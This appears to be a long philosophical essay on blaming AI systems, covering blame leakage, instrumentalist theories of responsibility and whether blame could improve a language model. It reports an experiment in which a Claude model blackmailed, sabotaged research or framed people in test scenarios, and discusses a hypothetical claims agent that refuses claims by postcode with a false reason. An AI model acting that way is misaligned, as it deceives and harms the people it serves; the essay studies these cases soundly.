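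Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user when the deployer could have taken it. The idea resembles the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a machine. The amount of leakage depends on what one thinks should have happened. In phase one, three jurors divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

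| Phase two | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so nothing leaked. Juror B divided each of the other three shares by 0.85, which brings the total back to 100% and preserves their proportions. B's answer leaked 8 points if the deployer should have received the AI's whole share, and none if the three shares should have grown in proportion. Juror C's answer leaked by either standard, since the deployer ended up with less fault than before.

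Jurors blamed the AI in 97 cases. If the deployer should have absorbed all of that blame, some of it leaked to others in 71 cases (73%). By the proportional standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27%). That standard excludes two cases in which the AI had all the blame, since there were no other shares to scale up. The difference between the two figures comes from answers like B's. Someone who sees the AI as the deployer's employee or product will prefer the higher figure. The lower one is better evidence that jurors turned against the victim or the user, though the victim's share grew in only 13 of those 26 cases. Even these counts may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds between answers, and no group answered twice with the AI still available to blame.

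In phase three, a third of the jurors learned ordinary rules, under which victims lose compensation in proportion to their own fault and each defendant pays only for their own share. For the rest, the researchers replaced one of these rules with one under which a small change in fault could sharply change a payment. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. A calculator showed the payments as jurors typed, so a sympathetic juror could see that cutting the victim's fault from 20% to zero would allow the victim to be compensated.

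Only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) moved across a threshold of fault at which liability changes sharply, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who had learned the ordinary rules. None of the jurors who explained such a change mentioned money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could have to pay everyone's share, assuming that it had led the user to think the manuscript was safe, although the story contained no such assurance. Many jurors, however, had little temptation to change their findings. Under contributory negligence, only 23% of verdicts initially assigned the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers most expected changes.

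### What the stories leave out

Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that what people say in response to vignettes may differ from what they do. Participants also know things that real victims don't. The bank story tells them at the start that investigators have established that the AI hacked the accounts, whereas the insurance claimant has only a letter about a missing document.

People who give a machine 70 points of blame might blame it as they would a person, or only in the sense that they blame the weather for a road closure. *Crossed Wires* (2022) questions the common assumption that the ordinary concepts of blame and responsibility apply only to certain agents. If these concepts apply more widely, a high rating for a robot is weak evidence that people regard it as a moral agent.

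Better surveys would remove some of these doubts, but they would still only describe the current convention for assigning blame. Even if most people hold a human more responsible when their teammate is an AI, that is no reason to think that the clerk deserves more blame, or that blaming clerks works better than blaming insurers.

### Blame as a diagnostic signal

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, but that blaming them can still give investigators useful evidence, which is lost when people dismiss the blame as scapegoating. The paper starts with a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied patients care that their doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite a 90% error rate because it expected fewer than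 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that humans made every coverage decision.

Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI into three kinds, each suggesting a different failure. Complaints from people who don't know how the system reached its answer suggest that its design lacks transparency. Complaints that the system overruled someone, or left them unable to intervene, suggest that an organisation has given it too much authority. Outrage that a system could do such a thing at all suggests that it has breached a shared norm, and that a technical repair may not be enough.

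A company may be happy for the public to blame its algorithm, because this draws attention away from its executives. Killoran and Park accept this danger, and want investigators to treat such blame as a reason to examine what people at the company decided. That seems sensible, but they do not test whether their three categories lead investigators to the right party. Whom people blame also depends on what they know. A claimant who believes the letter about the missing document has no reason to complain about the software agent, and will more likely blame the clerk or their own filing. An insurer that relied on complaints to find faults in its software would miss many of the refusals that came with a convincing false reason.

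## Justifying responsibility by its effects

If blame is partly a convention, anyone who wants to keep it has to explain what good it does. Instrumentalists go further and hold that this good justifies blame. Their view is easiest to examine in a case that involves only people. Suppose a clerk at an insurer sees that a claim was refused for lack of a document that is in the file, but lets the refusal stand because it is nearly time to go home. The clerk has done wrong, and an instrumentalist asks what blaming the clerk would achieve.

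### The simple theory

Moritz Schlick came to this question through the problem of free will. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including what people choose. Many philosophers have thought that if determinism is true, nobody is free and so nobody is responsible. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick blamed this worry on a misunderstanding of the word "law". A legal law orders people to do things and threatens them if they don't, but a law of nature only describes what happens. The laws of psychology don't force people to want what they want, just as the laws of astronomy don't force the planets to move. Schlick thought that people also confuse a law without exceptions with one that compels.

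Schlick proposed as a psychological law that people choose whichever option they find most pleasant to contemplate. The law allows for unselfish choices. A child may give a friend the bigger piece of cake because the thought of the friend's disappointment spoils the pleasure of keeping it. If choices depend on motives, blame can change them by supplying new motives. A clerk who would rather go home than reopen a file might reopen it to avoid a reprimand. Determinism then doesn't threaten blame, since blame relies on people's choices having causes.

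*Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson, 2018) quotes the theory's best-known illustration, from *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (Smart, 1961). Tommy is too stupid to do his schoolwork, and no threat or promise will change that. Another boy is merely lazy. Even if his environment entirely determines whether he does his homework, a threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. It makes sense to hold the lazy boy responsible, but not Tommy, because blame can influence only the lazy boy. On this theory, being responsible is just being open to influence by praise and blame.

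The theory explains ordinary excuses fairly well. People don't usually blame someone who was pushed or couldn't have known better, and blame would generally do little to change behaviour in such cases. For example, if a clerk's screen never displayed the document, no threat would have led the clerk to overturn the refusal.

### What the simple theory gets wrong

In 1951 the philosopher C. A. Campbell pointed out that punishing a dog for running off with its master's chops may well improve its conduct. If that is enough for responsibility, the dog counts as responsible, and so does a toddler who stops drawing on the wallpaper after a scolding. The theory also excludes some people it should include. If the lazy clerk despises the manager and will ignore anything the manager says, a reprimand would not work, so the clerk's contempt becomes an excuse.

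Another standard complaint is that the theory permits blaming the innocent. Suppose the insurer can't tell which of its 200 clerks let the refusal stand, so it publicly reprimands one at random, and the other 199 start checking their files. The reprimand has done a lot of good, but its target was probably innocent. Smart mostly discussed effects on the person blamed, and Jefferson notes that he didn't consider blaming Tommy as a lesson to the other boys. But Smart was a utilitarian, and Richard Arneson, who has tried to repair the theory, observes that Smart might have accepted blaming someone for this purpose if the overall effects were good.

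*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture to the British Academy, was the most influential criticism. It started from how much people mind about each other's intentions. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes". People sometimes suspend these attitudes and take an "objective" attitude instead, treating someone as a case to manage or cure, as they might with a person who has a severe mental illness.

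Strawson complained that instrumentalists describe all blame as a way of managing people. He said that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as people understand it. A manager who reprimands a clerk only to change the clerk's output has stopped treating the clerk as a fellow member of a moral community. Strawson also thought that an objective attitude towards all offenders would soon become an objective attitude towards everyone, and he wondered who except the authorities could carry out such a policy.

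Strawson accepted that blame influences behaviour and that people may have good reason to drop or change a particular practice if it doesn't work. But he held that the general framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. Later instrumentalists have accepted much of his description of blame while trying to provide the justification he thought impossible.

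### Justifying the practice, not each act

Teachers mark exams partly because marks encourage students to learn. Marks do this only if teachers award them for the answers. The goal of encouraging learning therefore supports a rule of marking only the answers, rather than giving each student whatever mark would encourage that student most.

Manuel Vargas gives responsibility a similar two-level structure in *Building Better Beings* (2013). At the upper level, the practice of holding people responsible is worth having because it makes them more sensitive to moral considerations. At the lower level, people judge particular cases by the practice's own rules about what someone did, knew and intended. A manager judging the lazy clerk should therefore ask whether the clerk saw the document and could have acted on it. The clerk's likely reaction to a reprimand doesn't affect whether the clerk is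 blameworthy.

On Vargas's account, praise and blame work largely by getting people to internalise norms. A new clerk may check files only to avoid a reprimand. After some years, the same clerk may check them even when nobody would notice, because cheating a claimant has come to seem wrong. Vargas thinks praise and blame often produce this change.

This deals with several of the earlier problems. The contemptuous clerk is blameworthy even though the reprimand will fail, and the clerk the insurer picked at random is not blameworthy. People can also be sincere when they blame. Jefferson, who accepts the two-level structure, argues that real resentment and guilt may teach people better than a calculated performance would, because emotion makes wrongdoing less attractive. She compares this to Peter Railton's suggestion that people may do more good if they don't always aim at it.

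The problem of the innocent can return at the upper level, however, because a practice that occasionally allowed scapegoats might make people more sensitive to moral considerations than one that never did. Vargas answers that other moral principles, such as fairness, can limit what the practice may do to achieve its goal. This protects the innocent clerk, but it relies on fairness rather than on the effects of blame.

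McCormick (2013), in *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, argues more generally that even if Vargas is right that the practice promotes something valuable, that alone doesn't establish how we should treat the people we hold responsible. For example, clerks might become more honest if their employer read their private letters, but this wouldn't entitle the employer to read them. McCormick proposes giving special weight to widespread judgements about concrete cases that provoke strong feeling. A theory would then have to fit the common judgement that the randomly chosen clerk has been wronged, whatever the effects.

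### Is the repaired theory really different?

Harland argues that Vargas's theory is no different from the simple theory. Vargas doesn't require people who are sensitive to a moral consideration to recognise it as moral or to explain it. They may respond only to a nagging feeling, as when someone senses that a quiet friend needs consoling. Harland concludes that being sensitive to moral considerations is little more than being disposed to act morally without thinking of one's own advantage.

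Many creatures can do that. Researchers have observed children between 18 and 30 months old comforting people in distress, and rats freeing a caged companion and sharing food with it. If this is enough for responsibility, Vargas's account again counts toddlers, and perhaps dogs, as responsible.

Harland adds two invented cases. John grows up in a society that condemns homosexuality. Fear of hellfire and ostracism keeps him from acting on his desires, and eventually he finds homosexuality repellent without knowing why. Fred grows up in a liberal society, where his parents, teachers and friends punish him for racist behaviour until he finds racism equally repellent, also without knowing why. Although only Fred has learned something true, both learned in the same way, and Harland sees no more moral agency in one than in the other. Vargas could require people to examine their moral convictions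 carefully, but it would then be much less plausible that ordinary praise and blame produce the required ability.

The objection succeeds against the line Vargas draws between people and animals. Vargas also requires a responsible agent to have beliefs and be able to form and carry out plans, but a clever dog may come close to meeting that condition. But the more demanding option looks better than Harland allows. A person who cannot defend a complete moral outlook can still do more than flinch at racism. They might understand a complaint, offer an excuse, or see why an excuse fails. Blame that comes with an explanation could plausibly teach people to do these things, as Mr Knightley's rebuke taught Emma.

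Harland also remarks that defenders of the simple theory could adopt most of Vargas's repairs, including limits based on fairness. That is true, and whether the repaired theory works matters more than whether it deserves a new name. But anyone who adopted those repairs would no longer be judging each act of blame by its own results, which caused much of the trouble.

A separate objection concerns Vargas's test for whether someone had the ability to respond. Suppose the lazy clerk let the refusal stand at five o'clock on a Friday. If the clerk would have reopened the file on a suitable proportion of relevantly similar occasions, then by Vargas's test the clerk had the ability to respond and failed to use it. But someone has to decide which occasions are similar and what proportion is enough. Harland argues that nobody can do this without already knowing whether there is good reason to hold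 people like the clerk responsible, which makes the test redundant.

### Becoming responsible by being held responsible

Jefferson avoids that circle by dropping the separate test. On her account, a responsible agent is anyone whose moral agency can develop, or be maintained, through being held responsible. This susceptibility is general, so a person who ignores one manager can still be responsible. Development also requires moral understanding, not just better behaviour. This excludes dogs, because nobody expects a dog to understand why stealing food is wrong.

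This view has some awkward consequences. If there are psychopaths whom no amount of blame could teach to see moral reasons, they are not morally responsible, though other people may still call them cruel and use threats to restrain them. The dead cannot be influenced either, so strictly speaking they were blameworthy but no longer are. In separate work, Jefferson considers the worry that blaming the dead may achieve nothing while damaging their reputations, which many philosophers regard as a real harm to them.

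Children are a harder case because they are often easier to influence than adults. If responsibility increased with susceptibility, a six-year-old would be more responsible than her parents. Jefferson replies that responsibility depends on the capacity to be moved by moral reasons, which comes in degrees, and children have less of it. When Jane kicks Jimmy, her parents tell her off, ask how she would feel if someone kicked her, and perhaps take away half an hour of computer games. They hold her partly responsible, in line with her partial capacity. When a one-year-old hits someone, the parents only move the child's hand away and say no.

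Brandenburg, in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, argues that accounts of this type still treat children and adults too much alike, because on these accounts we hold both to norms for the same purpose. The objection has some merit, since few of the lazy clerk's colleagues would say they were educating the clerk. They may want the clerk to learn, but they also want the claimant to be paid and the clerk to admit letting everyone down.

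Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit give a different reason for thinking that responsibility depends on how others treat us. They argue that people are better able to respond to moral reasons when they know that others will judge them and may ask them to justify themselves. A clerk who expects to explain the day's refusals to a colleague may notice problems they would otherwise miss. The clerk's ability to do the right thing then depends partly on the colleague, and treating people as responsible helps them become responsible.

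This helps with a puzzle that *Addressed Blame and Hostility* (De Mesel, 2020) takes from the philosopher Benjamin Bagley. If sound reflection on existing motives would lead the clerk to accept the complaint, a hostile reproach seems unnecessary, since a reminder would do. If it wouldn't, the reproach seems futile. One possible answer is that the clerk's conclusion may not be settled yet, so blame can give the clerk a new reason, as Bernard Williams thought it could. But because the outcome is unsettled, it is also risky to treat someone as more responsible than they are, since the person blamed is harmed if the hoped-for ability never develops.

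Jefferson's view faces another form of that risk. She holds that the practice is justified partly by its effects on everyone who takes part, so blaming a person who isn't responsible might seem acceptable if others learned enough from it. She rejects this because a person must be responsible to be a fit target of blame, and no benefit to others can outweigh that requirement. She also doubts that people would learn much. Treating a severely autistic teenager who lashes out under stress as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of what moral agency requires.

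The first ground is a limit that she, like Vargas, places on the pursuit of good effects, and the second is a sensible empirical guess. She points out that one can justify responses to wrongdoing by their effects without being a consequentialist about everything. Her position is consistent, but the limit means that effects alone don't determine whom people may blame.

### Can blamers know what blame is for?

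Queloz (2020), in *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, accepts that blame has a function, which is to make people more responsive to moral reasons, but denies that this function justifies it. The argument asks us to imagine people who regard blame purely as a tool. From the blamer's side this looks possible. A manager who cares nothing for claimants might still believe that things go better when clerks do, and reprimand the lazy clerk for that reason alone. The problem arises for the clerk:

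1. The reprimand normally can't work unless the clerk thinks it is justified. Otherwise it may frighten or annoy the clerk, but it won't produce remorse.
2. The clerk can't think it is justified while remaining indifferent to claimants, because getting the clerk to care about them is the point of the reprimand.
3. Once the clerk does care, the clerk has a different justification for it, namely that an honest claimant was owed money and the clerk did nothing.

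The reprimand's usefulness therefore comes too late to be the clerk's reason for accepting it, because the reprimand is useful only once the clerk has changed, and by then the clerk already sees a moral reason for it. Queloz concludes that blame can work only if people accept reasons for it that don't depend on its working, and that this is why people who blame ordinarily focus on the wrong rather than on the benefits of blaming. Queloz calls a function "self-effacing" if it depends on people acting for other reasons.

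Two-level theories seem to allow for this, since their lower level consists of ordinary moral reasons, but Queloz thinks they still fail. A clerk who believed Vargas's theory would see cheating a claimant as grounds for blame only because it is useful for people to treat it that way. On reflection, the clerk would come to see the ordinary reasons as a helpful pretence and no longer be moved by them. Queloz calls this the alienation effect. McGeer, following Pettit, suggests that people could set the theory aside in daily life and return to it only when they notice signs that a situation is abnormal. Queloz, following Williams, replies that the two ways of thinking still have to fit together in one person's life.

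Dale Miller has defended consequentialists by arguing that reactive attitudes are resilient, so a person who briefly doubts their resentment will soon feel it again. Queloz answers that if reflection has so little power over our feelings, it can't improve them either, which makes the consequentialist's reflection pointless.

Queloz himself proposes keeping the function of blame in the background, as an explanation of why people blame one another for moral reasons. People can know about this function, and learning that blame meets a need in any human society may even reassure someone who suspects that it is a leftover superstition. But people should not weigh the function against the moral reasons when they decide whether blame is justified.

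In *Working out how blame works*, Jefferson rejects the claim that explaining blame and justifying it must be separate tasks. She argues that an instrumentalist could in principle use an account of blame's function to show that blame has morally good effects, though she thinks nobody has yet developed an adequate account. She also warns that such an account might not support blame, because explaining how blame makes people follow norms does not justify it if the norms are bad, as they were in Huckleberry Finn's town. This also weakens the reassurance Queloz hopes to offer.

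Her earlier paper suggests how an instrumentalist might answer the argument itself. In it, Jefferson agrees that evaluating what someone did is backward-looking. Effects matter afterwards, when people decide how to respond. The lazy clerk can consistently accept both that letting the refusal stand was wrong because of what it did to the claimant, and that a private talk is a better response than a public reprimand because it will do more good. Likewise, a student who knows that marks exist to encourage learning can accept a low mark because the answer was wrong.

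I think this reply succeeds against the three steps, which show that the clerk must accept some moral reason but not reject every other kind. Queloz would object that moral reasons claim to be the whole justification for blame. But people often don't treat them that way. They hold back from blaming someone who deserves it because blame would only make things worse, and they don't usually think this makes the wrong less real. Queloz is more persuasive about cases where the blamer is visibly calculating. A clerk who learned that the manager had rehearsed the angry tone for effect would probably feel manipulated and learn less from the reprimand.

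### Whether blame improves people

Instrumentalists justify blame by its effects, but blame may not have the right ones. A reprimand that gives no reason can teach people just to avoid being caught. Queloz gives the example of someone who notices that Tom dislikes seeing kittens tortured and decides to torture them when Tom isn't looking. Jefferson cites the philosopher Hanna Pickard on how irrational and unhelpful blame often is, and accepts that if people's current practices don't make them more responsive to moral reasons, they should abandon those practices where they can.

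The two-level structure makes the claim harder to test. One failed reprimand is no evidence against the practice, because the theory predicts that some will fail. The test has to compare the practice's overall effects with those of the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer reprimands 100 careless clerks, after which 30 check their files properly and 10 start hiding their mistakes. If a calm explanation would have led 40 to check and only 2 to hide their mistakes, the reprimands did worse than the alternative, even though more clerks improved than got worse. Real numbers would be difficult to get for a whole society, since there is no society without blame to compare with.

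This objection applies more strongly to some ways of blaming than to others. People plausibly become more considerate when others explain what they did wrong and expect an answer, but it is much less plausible that public humiliation has this effect. An instrumentalist can treat this difference as a reason to reform how people blame, but can't also claim that the theory justifies blame roughly as people practise it now.

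### The wrong kind of reason

Even excellent evidence that blame has good effects would not satisfy someone who believes blame must be deserved. Suppose someone offers to give a million dollars to a hospital if you resent your neighbour, who has done nothing to you. You would have a strong reason to try, but your neighbour would be no more blameworthy. Usefulness seems to be the wrong kind of reason, because it bears on whether resentment would be good to have, not on whether the neighbour deserves it.

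The two-level theorist can agree about the neighbour, since the practice's own rules allow us to condemn only people who have done wrong. The believer in desert will then ask why those rules have any authority. Vargas answers that following them makes us better people, and he thinks this gives desert at least some support. For a retributivist such as Michael Moore, this is the wrong support, because the good in punishment is simply that someone who deserves it gets it, whatever happens afterwards.

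Klaus Barbie, the Nazi official who tortured children in Lyon, did not face a court in person until 1987. Most people who learn what he did feel indignation, and they would still feel it if told that it would improve nobody. Jefferson's account allows them to judge that his acts were monstrous and that he was responsible for them. It requires some further benefit only when they ask what to do about it. A retributivist thinks this leaves something out, because it would have been right for Barbie to suffer for those acts even if his suffering had helped no one.

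The instrumentalist has a stronger case about the suffering than about the indignation. If a punishment would deter nobody and comfort no victim, the claim that someone should carry it out anyway rests on an intuition that many people don't share. But the retributivist is right that good effects can't by themselves make a person blameworthy. In the office with 200 clerks, a reprimand might have worked equally well on any of them, but only one had seen the document and gone home.

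## What blaming the system itself can achieve

If good effects can justify blame, they might justify blaming a machine. In the insurance case, the claimant could accuse the automated agent of cheating them, whether or not it deserves the accusation. Altehenger and Menges argue in *The point of blaming AI systems* that people have some reason to do this, because blaming a person has several good effects and enough of them remain when the target is an AI system.

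They call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that others may outweigh, so they don't claim that anyone ought, all things considered, to blame a machine. Their claim covers only systems that represent the world, have something like goals and act on both. Toddlers and wild animals also meet that standard, so meeting it doesn't make a system blameworthy. They leave open exactly what blame is, but they count open anger, silent resentment and calmly ending a friendship as forms of it.

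### What survives when the target is a machine

Altehenger and Menges give up only one function of blame, retribution. It requires the target to suffer, and they deny that even a guilty target's suffering is good. They also doubt that blame can harm a machine. They suggest that harming something requires causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or lowering its quality of life. A claimant who swears at the claims agent probably does none of these things.

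The point about desires is less secure than the rest. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) describes a computer-game character that learns from a player's feedback. On one prominent theory of desire, they say, the character wants positive feedback for its own sake. Blame would frustrate that desire, so either frustrating a desire isn't always harmful or blame can harm some machines a little.

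Blame can change a machine's behaviour only if the machine, or someone in charge of it, registers the blame and responds. A system might pass complaints to a human supervisor, who changes its priorities if the complaints are justified. Or engineers might train it on many examples of blame, so that it recognises and learns from new ones by itself. Altehenger and Menges add that a machine could be easier to improve than a person, because it has no weakness of will and needn't respond to accusations with counter-accusations. They are right about systems that have a way to respond to blame, but an automated claims agent without one will treat the next claimant as it treated the last. They are also too confident that learning from blame will improve a system's behaviour, since the system may learn the wrong lesson.

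Blame can also start a conversation in which the accused explains, apologises or asks for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems, including chatbots, can take part in this way. But people discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can't reply, and learn from doing so. Pedestrians could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts quick journeys ahead of their safety, without the car taking part. However, slaveholders were responsible for what they did, which is part of why people still discuss them. The comparison shows that the target of blame need not reply, but not that blame works as well when the target isn't responsible. People can also discuss a dangerous car without blaming it, as they would a dangerous bridge.

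Protest doesn't require anything from the machine either. People protest against dictators who will never hear about it, partly to assure fellow victims that nobody should treat them this way. However, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) explains that protesters are usually thought to challenge a moral claim implicit in the wrongdoer's action, such as that the victim doesn't matter. An automated claims agent probably makes no such moral claim when it refuses people from one postcode. An insurer that knows about the pattern and leaves it in place does seem to make one, so the insurer is the better target.

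Blame also signals to onlookers that the blamer cares about a norm. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who rebukes it shows solidarity with the customers it ignored, even if the robot doesn't understand the rebuke. But such signals are more credible when they are a burden to send, and rebuking a robot is easy because it won't take offence or retaliate. A complaint to the restaurant's owner would usually be better evidence of the diner's commitment.

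The last function of blame is managing relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to change one's attitudes accordingly. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens is careless over a staff plan, and Altehenger and Menges imagine his employer giving the job to somebody else. If an AI system drew up the plan and began to neglect it to search for bargains, its users could respond similarly by ordering a new system. For blame to serve this function, the machine must make decisions and meet the standards of the relationship regularly, not just by accident.

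It makes sense to stop relying on a bad system, but people also stop relying on a faulty thermometer, and they don't usually call this blame. Altehenger and Menges reply that people blame ferry companies and charities by withdrawing their trust, and that people have relationships with pets too. But companies and charities contain people who can see what went wrong. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue more generally that corporations are the wrong model for AI. Pets are a closer comparison, but someone who plays less with a dog that bit them may only be trying to avoid another bite.

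### How blame could change a language model

Protest and signalling work through the people who witness them. Whether blame can improve the machine depends on how the machine works. Suppose the insurer's agent runs on a large language model. The *model* is a network with learned numbers, called weights. An *instance* is one run of that model, such as its conversation with one claimant. As Tim Duffy points out, what a language model does depends on its weights, the text it is given and chance. Blame can change the text or, less directly, the weights.

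The claimant could tell the agent that the document is in the file and that the agent has treated their street unfairly. The agent might then reopen the claim, because the complaint is now part of the text it is working from. Unless the software saves a note of the exchange, the correction affects only that conversation, and a neighbour who claims the next day will get the same refusal.

The developer could instead collect complaints and use them in later training. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, suggests equipping robots with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which people's negative reactions make the behaviour that provoked them less likely. Training a language model this way would change its weights and so affect every later conversation with the updated model. It would not change the instance that refused the claim, because that conversation is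 over.

This method also depends on what people complain about. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 claimants because of their postcode but tells them a document is missing, and 100 of them complain. If 95 of those believe the explanation and complain only about the paperwork, the training may mostly teach the model to ask for documents more politely.

An engineer could also repair the system directly, for example by removing addresses from claims before the agent reads them. The repair covers every instance the insurer runs and lasts until someone changes the software. But the weights stay the same, so another insurer that uses the same model may still have the problem. In this case, blaming the agent works by persuading the engineer, without teaching the agent anything, and the claimant could have achieved the same result by complaining to the insurer.

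Duffy leans towards holding the instance, rather than the model, responsible for what it does. Instances of a model share only a loose identity and have little or no memory of each other's conversations, so it seems unfair to hold one accountable for another's actions. Duffy compares this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps branching and other branches contain other versions of you. You might be responsible for what a version of you did in a very similar branch, but not in one that split off long ago.

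That answer fits badly with Duffy's preference for forward-looking views. By the time a developer trains on the complaint, the instance that refused the claim has finished, and only the model can improve. On Jefferson's account, the instance would be like a dead wrongdoer, whom blame can no longer influence. Someone who justifies blame by its effects should therefore aim most of it at the model, and blame an instance only while its conversation continues. The problem is smaller for agents that run for months and remember what they have done, because the agent that receives the complaint can itself act differently next time.

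### Teaching a model reasons

Even if a developer trains on complaints, the lesson may not carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar incentives lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

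A different set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself was never tempted. Claude rewrote each answer to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

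Training can also correct a fault in test conditions without correcting it elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A claims agent that learned from complaints to stop penalising one postcode might therefore still penalise others.

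The training in these experiments was closer to moral education than to blame. Nobody accused the model of a wrong it had committed, and in the advice examples the assistant hadn't done anything wrong. It was like parents talking through a story about lying with a child who hasn't lied. The results suggest that a model can learn more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks that blame works by teaching reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether reproaching a model improves it. Training on complaints comes nearer to blame, because it responds to something the system did. Even then, the claimant blames the system, while the developer may adjust it without disapproving of it.

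### Whether a system could be blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. Gogoshin (2021) argues that some robots could meet the standard of responsibility that people actually apply to each other. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house but stay in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. Your friend's resentment stings, which may make you keep your promises in future. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not your friend resented it, so the sting isn't the moral reason to keep promises. People also can't observe each other's motives, and they often praise someone for being helpful without asking whether that person just wanted to impress bystanders. Gogoshin concludes that being responsible, in the sense these practices reflect, requires only the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, which a robot could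 have without feelings or good motives.

Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for moral responsibility. An automated claims agent that consistently cheats people from one postcode may lack it too, in which case the systems that people most want to blame don't qualify as responsible. Gogoshin also admits that robots can't feel guilt or receive forgiveness, so blaming them would create a "blame vacuum" and encourage scapegoating. As a remedy, Gogoshin proposes institutions that take responsibility for wrongdoers who can't, and that help their victims. By 2024, Gogoshin was assuming that AI cannot be morally responsible in the sense of deserving blame or praise, and was asking whether people's blaming practices are worth protecting.

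Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also argues that people might hold machines responsible, but by more than one standard. Gogoshin explains that this approach distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which reflect someone's character, their regard for others and their judgement. A machine could be responsible in one of these ways and not the others. Tigard doubts, however, that sanctions would work as well on a system that had surpassed humans in general intelligence.

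Altehenger and colleagues concentrate on character. They imagine a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he comes across a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would cause a delay and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit, does the same thing for the same reasons. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy for his indifference, Tesber is too.

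The argument uses a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, someone is blameworthy for an act if it is explained by an intrinsic desire for something bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good. An intrinsic desire is one that doesn't depend on a more basic desire. Altehenger and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Tesber can have intrinsic desires. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and Tesber's learning system treats profit in this way.
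2. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
3. The lack of that desire explains what Tesber did, because its engineers could easily have given it the desire, and it would then have stopped.

The third step needs the word "easily" because an absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing could easily have been present. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens didn't grant everyone eternal life. The same condition excludes dogs and toddlers, who could not easily have acquired a desire to avoid killing people. Tesber shows only a lack of good will. To illustrate ill will, Altehenger and colleagues imagine a combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets.

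It is strange that Tesber's blameworthiness should depend on how easily its engineers could have changed it, since this seems a better reason to blame the engineers. Altehenger and colleagues say that the designers may be blameworthy as well. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be responsible because other agents engineer their characters. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would still be ruthless if an unfortunate childhood or an evil neuroscientist had made him that way. That is a fair reply, but it works partly because they mean so little by "blameworthy". In their sense, it is fitting to judge Tesber negatively and disapprove of what it did, but it doesn't therefore deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation. Calling the taxi ruthless in this sense adds little to saying that it gives no weight to human life.

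Duffy argues more directly that language models can be moral agents. They respond to good arguments, and Duffy thinks they have about as much free will as people, whose actions depend on genes, environment and chance. Duffy has no idea whether models have the consciousness that deserving praise or blame may require, but gives desert less weight than good effects. Duffy proposes trying to persuade models that they are moral agents, in the hope that they will act more consistently on their values. Duffy opposes rewarding and punishing them, because those incentives work only while people keep control, and a model that wants to be good may not need them. The Anthropic experiments give Duffy's proposal some support, since training on stories about admirable AIs also improved the models' behaviour, but they did not test whether telling a model that it is responsible helps.

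### Commitment and norms

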